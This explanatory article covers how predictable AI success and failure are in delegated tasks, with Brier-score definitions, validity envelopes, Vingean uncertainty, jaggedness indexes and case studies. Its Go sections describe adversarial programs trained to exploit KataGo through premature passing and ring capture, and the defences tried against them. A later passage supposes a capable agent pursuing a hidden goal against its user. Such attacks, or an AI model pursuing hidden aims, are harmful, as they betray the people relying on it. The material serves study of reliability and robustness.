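# Unpredictability of AI Capabilities and Failures in Delegated Tasks

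## What it means for an AI system to be unpredictable

An AI system is unpredictable when it is difficult to tell in advance whether it will succeed at a particular task and, if it fails, what will go wrong. The problem is older than today's language models, but it has become more pressing as people turn to AI agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, files or program code. A person might ask one to compare insurance offers, tidy up a customer database or fix a software bug, and come back later for the result.

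Work of this kind is a delegated task. The person does not watch the steps and may not be able to check the outcome fully. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. Of the task properties it lists, verifiability and reversibility bear most directly on unpredictability. An automatic checker can confirm a mathematical proof, while open-ended research needs slow and expensive human review. A person can delete a draft email but cannot take back one the agent has sent. When results are easy to check and mistakes are easy to undo, a person can tolerate an agent that fails unexpectedly. Otherwise the person depends on a forecast of how the task will go, even if that forecast is only a hunch.

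### Four things that may be hard to foresee

People call AI systems unpredictable for several different reasons, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defines unpredictability, in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) and again in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), as people's inability to precisely and consistently predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. For a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, he offers a proof by contradiction: a person who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. He accepts that statistical forecasts could still beat chance. The argument also does not settle whether people can predict outcomes. Someone may be unsure which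 actions a more skilled agent will take but confident of the result, a situation that writers on the subject call Vingean uncertainty.

Predicting whether an AI system will succeed at a task is different from predicting exactly what it will do. Passengers in a self-driving car want to know whether it will get them there safely, and they don't need to know every turn of the wheel. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) centre their account in *Predictable artificial intelligence* on predicting success. They define validity as how good the outcome of a task is on the measure that matters, such as correctness or safety. They argue that validity should be easier to predict than behaviour, because much of what happens on a journey, such as another driver's lane change or the exact moment of braking, makes no difference to whether the car arrives. People also often want behaviour they could not have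 foreseen, for instance when they ask for the text of a wedding invitation.

The kind of failure can also be unpredictable. Someone may know that an agent fails one time in ten without knowing whether the next failure will be a badly formatted file or a deleted one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) criticises the usual success rates for hiding this difference. It measures the severity of harm separately and leaves it out of the overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

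Finally, a model's abilities may be hard to predict before it is trained. Developers forecast them from quantities such as computing power and the amount of training data. These forecasts are fairly accurate for a model's average error on text, but that average does not show whether the model can do a particular job.

Most of what follows concerns success on a given task, because that is where researchers have a precise definition to work with.

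### Scoring a forecast

The definition needs a way of marking forecasts. A common one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0:

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

f is the forecast for one case, o is the outcome of that case, and N is the number of cases. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if the task succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

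Even a perfect forecaster cannot always reach zero. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows the bias exactly will say 0.7 before every toss, and the expected score is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

No other forecast does better on average. Forecasting 0.5 every time scores 0.25, and predicting heads with certainty scores 0.30. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the true probability. Log loss is another proper rule, but the best score for the same coin under log loss is about 0.61, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same rule.

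If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from chance, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, and no amount of study will remove it. The second term comes from missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as the forecaster learns more. For the coin, a forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25, of which 0.21 comes from chance and 0.04 from missing knowledge.

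### The formal definition

Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the lowest expected loss that any predictor from a chosen family can reach when it forecasts validity:

Q(p, E, F_b) = min over p̂ in F_b of 𝔼 [ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

The symbols have the following meanings.

- i, s and u are the instance (one particular task, such as one journey), the AI system and the user.
- E is the distribution of such combinations, in other words the mix of tasks, systems and users that occurs in practice.
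- V is validity, v is the value it takes in a given case, and p is the true probability of each value for a given i, s and u.
- p̂ is a predictor, a rule that turns information about the instance, system and user into a forecast of V.
- F_b is a family of predictors whose training and running costs stay within a budget b.
- S is a proper scoring rule, such as the squared gap in the Brier score, and 𝔼 is the average over cases from E and outcomes from p.

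In principle, one would have every predictor that the budget allows forecast a very large sample of tasks, then take the lowest average loss. In practice, nobody can test every such predictor. The average loss of any real forecaster is therefore an upper limit on that lowest loss. It measures how well people have predicted the system so far, and somebody may do better.

The budget is in the formula because unpredictability depends on who is predicting and with what means. Zhou and colleagues explain the reason in an earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023): some phenomena look unpredictable until a new method, or simply more effort, brings out a pattern. The same agent can be unpredictable to a new customer and fairly predictable to an engineer with a year of test records. (Forecasts may come from people, from the AI system itself or from a separate model.)

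In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) used five methods to forecast whether an agent would succeed or fail at a task, each using different information. They studied 68 agents on 99 of the easiest tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition for simple navigation agents. In these tasks, an agent has to reach a reward in an open three-dimensional arena.

| What the predictor used | Brier score |
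|---|---|
| The more common outcome, stated with certainty | 0.453 |
| The average success rate of all agents | 0.248 |
| Each agent's own success rate | 0.176 |
| The agent, plus the reward's size, its distance and whether it lay in front or behind | 0.154 |
| The agent, plus all the recorded features of the task | 0.148 |

The loss fell by two thirds between the crudest forecast and the best, even though the agents and tasks were the same. Three well-chosen features reduced the loss nearly as much as the full set. More recent work suggests the same for language models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a method that forecasts success on unfamiliar tasks from a profile of the model's abilities.

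How much of the remaining 0.148 is due to chance, and how much a better predictor could eliminate, cannot be determined from the scores alone. If a system and its surroundings were fully deterministic, a predictor with unlimited data and computing power could in theory bring Q close to zero, though finding that predictor may be hopeless in practice. In *Liability regimes in the age of AI*, Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) observe that "frozen" systems, which no longer change while in operation, are unpredictable too. They attribute this to training data that cover the possible inputs poorly and to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely. They add that in models with an internal state, a small variation in that state can change the result for the same input.

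A low value of Q does not mean that a system performs well. Zhou and colleagues imagine a language model that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments. A version that always picks the right department and a version that always picks a wrong one both have an unpredictability of zero. Simple behaviour does not guarantee a low value either. A version that sends every complaint to the fourth department is right 15% of the time. Its next action is certain, but to predict which complaints it will get right, a forecaster has to work out where each complaint belongs, which is the task the model was given. A version that chooses at random is right 20% of the time, and studying the complaint does not help a forecaster predict when. Zhou and colleagues give the predictability of this version as 0.20, meaning the share of cases in which the best forecaster would correctly predict success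 or failure. That figure seems to be an error, since a forecaster who always predicted failure would be correct in 80% of cases.

### Six cars with the same average

The paper's main illustration is a set of six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F. Each has an average validity of 62.5%, so they would tie in a ranking based on that average. They differ in where their failures fall on a grid of how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is.

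A simple S-shaped (logistic) curve predicts system A's success quite well from how winding the road is. The same kind of curve predicts system B's success from fog. Predicting the success of C and D requires both features. Neither feature, nor any simple combination of the two, predicts the success of E and F, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the failures of these two systems follow any pattern.

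Suppose each journey counts as a success or a failure. A forecaster who knows only the average will predict 0.625 before every trip and get a Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234, for all six systems. If the forecaster also has a road map, the score for A improves sharply. Adding a weather report improves the scores for B, C and D too. E and F stay hard to forecast, and showing whether their failures are truly random would take another feature or a more flexible predictor.

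Burnell and colleagues give the example of two cars with similar success rates: one struggles on winding roads in heavy fog, while the other copes with any weather but occasionally crashes for no visible reason. They found a similar contrast between two agents in a competition, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion. Their success rates were similar, but Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, while Sparklemotion succeeded and failed across the whole range of reward sizes and distances with little discernible pattern. Burnell and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru may be the better one to deploy.

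They also show that an average can easily mislead. Suppose an agent reaches the reward in 50 of 100 trials, and then passes 1,000 more in which the reward is directly in front of it. Its success rate rises to about 95%, but it is no better at finding its way. Q also depends on the mix of tasks in E, so an agent that is easy to forecast on a standard test may be much harder to forecast on the jobs a particular office gives it.

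### The validity envelope

An imperfect system can still be useful if people know where it works. Zhou and colleagues use the term "validity envelope" for the set of conditions under which people can forecast, with small error, that the system will work well enough. Formally, it is the largest part of E in which expected validity is at least ω and the forecasting loss is at most σ. The user chooses both limits.

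Both limits are necessary. Conditions under which a car always crashes are perfectly predictable, but they fail the test on ω. Suppose that under other conditions the car arrives nine times out of ten, and nothing distinguishes the failed trips in advance. Those conditions would pass with ω set at 0.9, but the best possible Brier score would be 0.09, so a user who had set σ at 0.05 would have to exclude them. For system A, the envelope would be a range of road shapes, regardless of fog.

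Zhou and colleagues contrast the aim of building "predictably valid" systems with two older aims. A predictably valid system may fail often, as long as people can tell beforehand where it will fail. Software engineers have tried to build systems that are provably correct on every input, which is no longer feasible for general-purpose AI. Machine-learning researchers have settled for systems that are probably correct, meaning good on average.

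Mapping an envelope can be laborious because conditions interact. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) reports an attempt to certify small steering networks on two routes, a highway and an arterial road. The arterial road had more straight stretches but much tighter bends, with a minimum radius of 22–27 metres against 45–63 on the highway. Fog proved harder to certify on the arterial road at every network size and image resolution. In one set of trials, sixteen separately trained networks drove 83 laps against a strict pass mark and none passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it. Yet the teacher network, from which the smaller ones were derived, drove that road in fog within the permitted error, using 70–77% of the allowance. The researchers ruled out network size and bad luck in training, and concluded that the road was the cause. Certification in fog on the highway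 was therefore little evidence that a network could handle fog on the arterial road, so mapping an envelope requires testing combinations of conditions as well as each condition alone.

### What predictability is worth to the person who delegates

The same reasoning applies to office work. Suppose a person has 100 jobs to delegate and can choose between two agents, each of which would succeed on 90 and fail on 10. A success scores 1, an unnoticed failure scores −20, and a job the person does not delegate scores 0.

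The first agent's failures all fall in one class that the person can recognise, such as jobs involving scanned invoices. The person withholds those ten, delegates the other 90, and ends with +90. The second agent's failures are scattered, so the person has no reason to withhold one job rather than another, delegates all 100, and ends with 90 − (10 × 20) = −110. Rabanser and colleagues make the general point that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

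Under the definition, the person can forecast the first agent perfectly, with a Brier score of 0. For the second, the best available forecast is 0.9 every time, which scores 0.09. This is lower than the coin's 0.21 only because the agent rarely fails. The person cannot predict any individual failure, so it is unwise to compare Brier scores between systems with different success rates.

The person could refuse to use the second agent and end at 0. At these stakes, a job is worth delegating only if its chance of success is above 20/21, or about 95%, and none of the second agent's jobs meets that threshold. If the second agent succeeded at 96 jobs in 100 and its failures were still scattered, the total would be +16. With 99 successes, the total would be +79, which is still less than the first agent earns with 90.

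These results depend heavily on how much the person loses from each failure. If the person noticed mistakes at once and lost only 1 for each, the second agent would earn +80 and the choice between the two agents would hardly matter. The person needs only rough knowledge of the first agent. Someone who cautiously withholds 30 jobs, including the ten bad ones, still ends at +70.

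## Why unpredictable is not the same as better than humans

An agent whose failures are scattered is hard to predict because people can't tell in advance which jobs it will get wrong. A chess program that beats its own programmers is also hard to predict, but because it finds moves they would not have thought of. The two can look alike from outside, and people sometimes take strange behaviour for a sign of intelligence. Unpredictability is a reason to withhold work from an agent when it comes from scattered failures, but not when it comes from unforeseen moves by a program that reliably wins.

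### Vinge's principle

The idea that people cannot foresee what a greater intelligence will do is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, opens with Vinge recalling his attempt to write a story about such an intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told Vinge that nobody could write it. The difficulty is that an author cannot give a character a cleverer plan than the author can devise.

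Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. The programmers wanted a machine that played better than they did, so they had to give up predicting its exact moves.

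The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. The game is small enough for people to play perfectly too, so a machine cannot surprise them with a better strategy.

A reader's comment under the Arbital article objects that Deep Blue is a program, so somebody could in theory work through its calculations on paper and get every move right. That is true, but it would take impossibly long, and the person would be running the program rather than predicting its moves. The principle concerns prediction without a machine's help. The budget in the formal definition of unpredictability has a similar role, since a forecaster whose budget allows running a copy of the system may find its moves easy to predict.

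### Being sure of the result but not the moves

Vingean uncertainty is the state of mind that follows from the principle. For example, as a chess program improves, an observer becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

The essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but is confident of reaching the airport and would be just as confident if the trip started in another part of town.

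The same essay discusses what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster. The weak player can only guess at the best move in a given position, so they would predict the same move from either grandmaster. The belief affects only the predicted result, because the weak player gives Kasparov a higher chance of winning.

Even for Deep Blue, the forecast that it would win was far from certain against Kasparov. Its programmers knew that it would play to win, but not whether it would succeed. It lost their 1996 match, winning one game out of six, according to Scientific American. It won the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5, according to the University at Buffalo's *Chess and Informatics*. Against an ordinary club player, forecasting a Deep Blue win would have been very safe.

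### RandomBlue

A thought experiment helps distinguish being unpredictable from being skilled. Each time Deep Blue is about to move, an amateur writes down a probability for every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Yudkowsky first described such a player in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue.

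The amateur has exactly the same expectations about both opponents' next move in any given position, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue is weaker than the amateur because the amateur would always play the best move they could see, while RandomBlue plays that move only some of the time.

As an invented example, suppose the amateur always puts a combined 3% on moves that look like blunders, and Deep Blue does play such moves 3% of the time. RandomBlue then plays them just as often. Over 40 moves, the chance that it avoids them all is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, so it plays at least one in roughly 70% of games. These moves are usually real blunders when RandomBlue plays them, whereas Deep Blue usually plays them because its search has found something the amateur missed.

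An unexpected move should therefore change the amateur's forecast in opposite directions, depending on which program played it. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so a move the amateur thought unlikely is probably better than it looked, and the amateur should expect to lose more decisively. After an equally unlikely move from RandomBlue, the amateur should expect to win sooner.

The amateur can hold identical beliefs about every move but different beliefs about the game because they cannot calculate all the ways a game could unfold. With unlimited computing power, the amateur could forecast Deep Blue's move in every position with certainty, and RandomBlue would then play exactly like Deep Blue. Classical Bayesian decision theory assumes reasoners of this kind, who know every logical consequence of what they believe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that for them, knowing that an agent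 will act rationally is the same as knowing which policy it will follow. Real forecasters have to reason about the agent's aims and skill instead.

Deep Blue seems to have acted something like RandomBlue in the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* cites one of the machine's designers as saying that a glitch stopped Deep Blue from selecting a move it had analysed, so it played a random one. Kasparov took the move for deep strategy. He won that game but none of the next five. Andy Boyd, of the University of Houston, reports the writer Nate Silver's view that the move badly shook Kasparov's confidence, though Boyd adds that nobody will ever fully know how it affected his play. Kasparov's conclusion would have been right if Deep Blue had chosen the move, and he could not have known from the move alone that it was random.

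The example also counts against Yampolskiy's suggestion in *Unpredictability of AI* that surprise is roughly proportional to the gap in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. RandomBlue surprises the amateur as often as Deep Blue does, even though it plays worse than the amateur.

### Five cases

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when a person cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind. The classic cause is that the agent is more skilled than the person, but he also describes a system that is less competent than a person overall and searches among options people find hard to think about. Its strategies would be surprising and often bad.

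| Case | Is it better than humans? | Can a person foresee its steps? | Can a person foresee whether it will succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator doing long division | Yes, in speed and accuracy | Yes, it follows a fixed procedure | Yes |
| Deep Blue against an amateur | Yes | No | Yes, it will win |
| RandomBlue against the same amateur | No | No | Yes, it will probably lose |
| A language model failing an easy question | Not on that question | No | Often not |
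| A superhuman Go program against an opponent trained to beat it | Yes, in ordinary games | No | Not before researchers found the weakness |

*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) gives a language-model example from July 2026. A mathematician using the model Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. A couple of days later, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that the premise was wrong and the problem was still open.

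The likely cause is that the model's training data ended before the discovery. A user who knew this could have expected trouble, but one who knew only that a Claude model had just made the discovery might well have expected a good answer. Cook had asked only about earlier opinion, which the model could have described without knowing about the discovery.

### The Go program that lost to a weak player

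KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, to beat it. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, while the adversaries learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and had access to its neural network's move preferences. They could therefore predict many of KataGo's moves without being good at Go themselves.

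The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (without exploring possible continuations before each move). Its training used 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

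They repeated the training against the protected version and found a different weakness. The new "cyclic" adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it also worked when KataGo searched. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

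The same adversary loses to human amateurs, although it beats KataGo and KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three cannot be ranked from strongest to weakest. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

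KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning gave little warning of a loss. It typically stayed above 99% for most of a lost game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. Players had used KataGo as a partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

Some weaknesses of Go programs appear without a trained opponent. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled ladders, a pattern that novices learn. The risk of overconfidence was visible earlier. After AlphaGo's second win over a human champion, Yudkowsky (2016) discussed in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* how the program seemed to play games that looked even to human observers but that it eventually won. He later added a note that the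 way AlphaGo lost game four had at least partly invalidated the post.

### Attempts to repair the programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. This protected KataGo against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits per move.

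In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They attacked versions of KataGo that had practised much longer on hand-made attack positions. They ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and the Go program then learned to resist it. They also trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness.

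| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Protecting a program against any one fixed attack also took few resources, but the programs remained vulnerable to new attacks. The adversary in the table's first row needed only 6% of the computing power that had gone into training the program it beat. It used a new method, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

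Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring. Human players see little difference between them and find them about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to resist one could still lose to another. A person who saw KataGo handle the original attack would naturally but wrongly infer that it now understood rings. Tests on known failures therefore poorly predicted how the repaired program would do against a new opponent.

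Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and KataGo still beats people who play normally. But users can safely predict a KataGo win only against some opponents, and for years they had no way of knowing which ones.

### How skill and surprise are related

As a system becomes more reliable, its failures become rarer and therefore more surprising. If no feature of a task separates successes from failures, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The surprise of a single failure is log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads.

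| Success rate | Expected Brier score | Surprise of one failure | Average surprise per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.2 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 62.5% | 0.234 | 1.4 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 90% | 0.09 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |

The six imaginary cars succeed 62.5% of the time on average. At that rate, failures are common, and each carries only 1.4 bits of surprise. A system that succeeds 99% of the time is far easier to forecast, but each failure carries 6.6 bits, almost as much as seven heads in a row. A user may remember one such failure vividly and call the system unpredictable, although its Brier score is more than twenty times lower than at 62.5%.

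The table also shows that a system can become harder to predict as it improves. A system that succeeds 10% of the time is as predictable as one that succeeds 90% of the time. Improving from 10% to 50% makes a system more useful but harder to predict, and improving beyond 50% makes it easier to predict again. These figures don't measure harm, so a misspelt name and a deleted database count as equally surprising if they are equally rare.

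An observer's knowledge of the circumstances can affect predictability more than the system's success rate does. KataGo won 2.7% of its 1,000 games against the adversary at 4,096 visits. An observer who gave KataGo a 99% chance against every opponent would have a Brier score of about 0.95 on those games, close to the worst possible. An observer who knew the adversary's record and forecast 2.7% every time would score 0.026, even though KataGo's skill is the same in both cases.

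### A success that nobody foresaw

Successes can also be surprising. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map sends any two points that are close enough together to different places. The conjecture held that another polynomial map can then reverse the whole map.

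Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 July 2026 that this is false. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from his very casual post on social media. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), writes out the map that came from the work with Claude Fable:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

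The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so it meets the conjecture's condition. But it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A patient reader can check the three points by hand, and the determinant takes only a brief calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a computer proof checker in work dated the same day.

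Finding the map was much harder than checking it. For a general map of this degree, the formula in Tao's post gives 1,329 equations that must hold at once (the post prints 1,299, an arithmetic slip). Each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 adjustable numbers, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians explained the construction in geometric terms only afterwards, and Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for one step. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

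This was not a case of Vingean uncertainty, because nobody could have been confident of the result in advance. If the conjecture had been true, no amount of skill would have produced a counterexample. The lack of a forecast did little harm, since a wrong map would have failed the check and wasted only the time spent on it. Delegated work is rarely so easy to check. Yudkowsky uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases in which people would not recognise a solution even if they saw it beforehand, as when someone in the eleventh century is shown a sketch of an air conditioner. Mathematicians, by contrast, could confirm that the counterexample worked before they understood why.

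### When the goal or the competence is missing

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the passenger on the way to the airport assumes that the friend driving wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. The last assumption depends on the place as well as the driver, so an excellent driver may still get lost somewhere new. Similarly, KataGo was still playing to win against the cyclic adversary, but its competence did not extend to the positions it faced.

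When people know a system's goal but are unsure of its competence, they can still predict what it will aim at. To estimate whether it will succeed, they need test records and features of the task, such as the size and distance of a reward, which Burnell and colleagues used. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes an ideal "efficient" agent, which never makes a mistake that a person can predict. KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level but isn't efficient in this sense, because anyone who has read the Go studies can predict a specific mistake. In a comment under the article, a reader complains that it switches between focusing on extremely powerful agents and attributing most of the key difficulties to systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Today's language-model agents are uneven in this way.

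If a system is competent but its goal is unknown, its skill alone is not enough to predict whether the person will be satisfied. A driver who secretly wants the passenger to miss the flight will succeed more reliably if they are better at driving. Some of the system's methods may still be predictable. In Arbital's example, someone who finds a well-made alien machine could recognise pipes and superconducting cables as good ways to move materials and electricity without knowing what the machine was for. *Unpredictability of AI* quotes Michael Nielsen's suggestion that the laws of physics allow people to rule out some futures, even with a superior intelligence at work.

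The goal of delegated work is often only partly known. A request to "tidy up the customer database" leaves open whether old records should be deleted. Yampolskiy adds that most ways of reaching a desirable result have unwanted side effects. A passenger can correctly predict that a driver will reach the airport without knowing whether the driver will speed. Confidence in the result is therefore enough only when the steps do no harm.

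If a system's goal and competence are both in doubt, Vingean reasoning gives no forecast of success. Any forecast must then rest on the system's past record and on what it can physically do or has permission to do. In Yudkowsky's example, a novice cannot imagine every move a chess program might play but knows that it will not reach out and knock over the board. An agent that can read a database but not change it cannot delete the records, however badly it misunderstands the request. That forecast depends on the restriction having no gaps, and an engineer can test for gaps without knowing what the agent will try.

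## Uneven ability across tasks

A past record helps a forecaster only if success on one task is evidence about the next. For people, it usually is. An accountant who can merge the books of five companies can almost certainly add up a column of figures, since hardly anyone learns the first skill without the second. The same inference is unsafe for language models, which may solve a competition-level maths problem and then misjudge whether a short row of brackets is balanced.

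Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, stress that jaggedness is relative to people. A jagged model's strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from the usual human ones. Everyone is better at some things than at others, so a model with the usual human pattern would count as smooth.

Jaggedness makes the validity envelope harder to draw. A manager can often draw a human worker's envelope by difficulty, trusting the worker with everything below a certain level. If a model's failures don't follow human difficulty, its envelope will have holes. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, adds that these holes are often small and hard to see: a model can answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to one that looks much the same.

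### From Moravec's paradox to the consultants

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that perception, which people manage without effort, took far more computation than high-level reasoning. This became known as Moravec's paradox. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a similar mismatch within text alone. Morris and colleagues recall that it did well on complex language tasks but could not reliably do simple arithmetic.

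The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises. The researchers randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in writing prompts. In one assignment, developing a product and planning its launch, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

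The other assignment was a brand-strategy case in which the consultants had to reconcile spreadsheet figures with subtle clues in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the lesson. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the clues, and consultants tended to adopt its wrong conclusion. Both assignments resembled their daily work, and they had no obvious sign that GPT-4 would help with one and mislead them on the other.

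Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave the name "jagged technological frontier" to the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does poorly. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence". O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, thinks Dell'Acqua and colleagues' paper probably inspired Karpathy's phrase.

The experiment measured people working with a model rather than the model alone, and the harmful result comes from one case and one model from 2023. Models have since improved at this kind of work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four successive OpenAI models on 615 business-case questions. With partial credit, the average score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 87.2% for GPT-5.4. When only complete answers counted, it rose from 13.2% to 47.6%. A consultant using the newer model would get a mostly right answer far more often,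 but more than half of the answers would still be incomplete.

### A number for jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose an index that compares a model's profile with the human one. The first step is to choose a set of N tasks and a group of people to compare the model with on each. If the people score μ on average, with a standard deviation of σ, a model that scores x has a z-score of

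z = (x − μ) / σ

This is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. The second step is to clip extreme values. With a limit C of 3, a z-score of 40 becomes 3 and a z-score of −7 becomes −3, so that one task at which machines are vastly better cannot swamp all the others. The last step is to take the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′ around their mean z̄′:

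J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ − z̄′)² ]

Their worked example has two tasks: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025, z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1, score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
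| ARC-AGI-1, z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

No z-score reaches 3, so clipping has no effect here. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores each lie about 1.50 from their mean, so its J is about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's J is 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks, and its ability is more even by this measure because it improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

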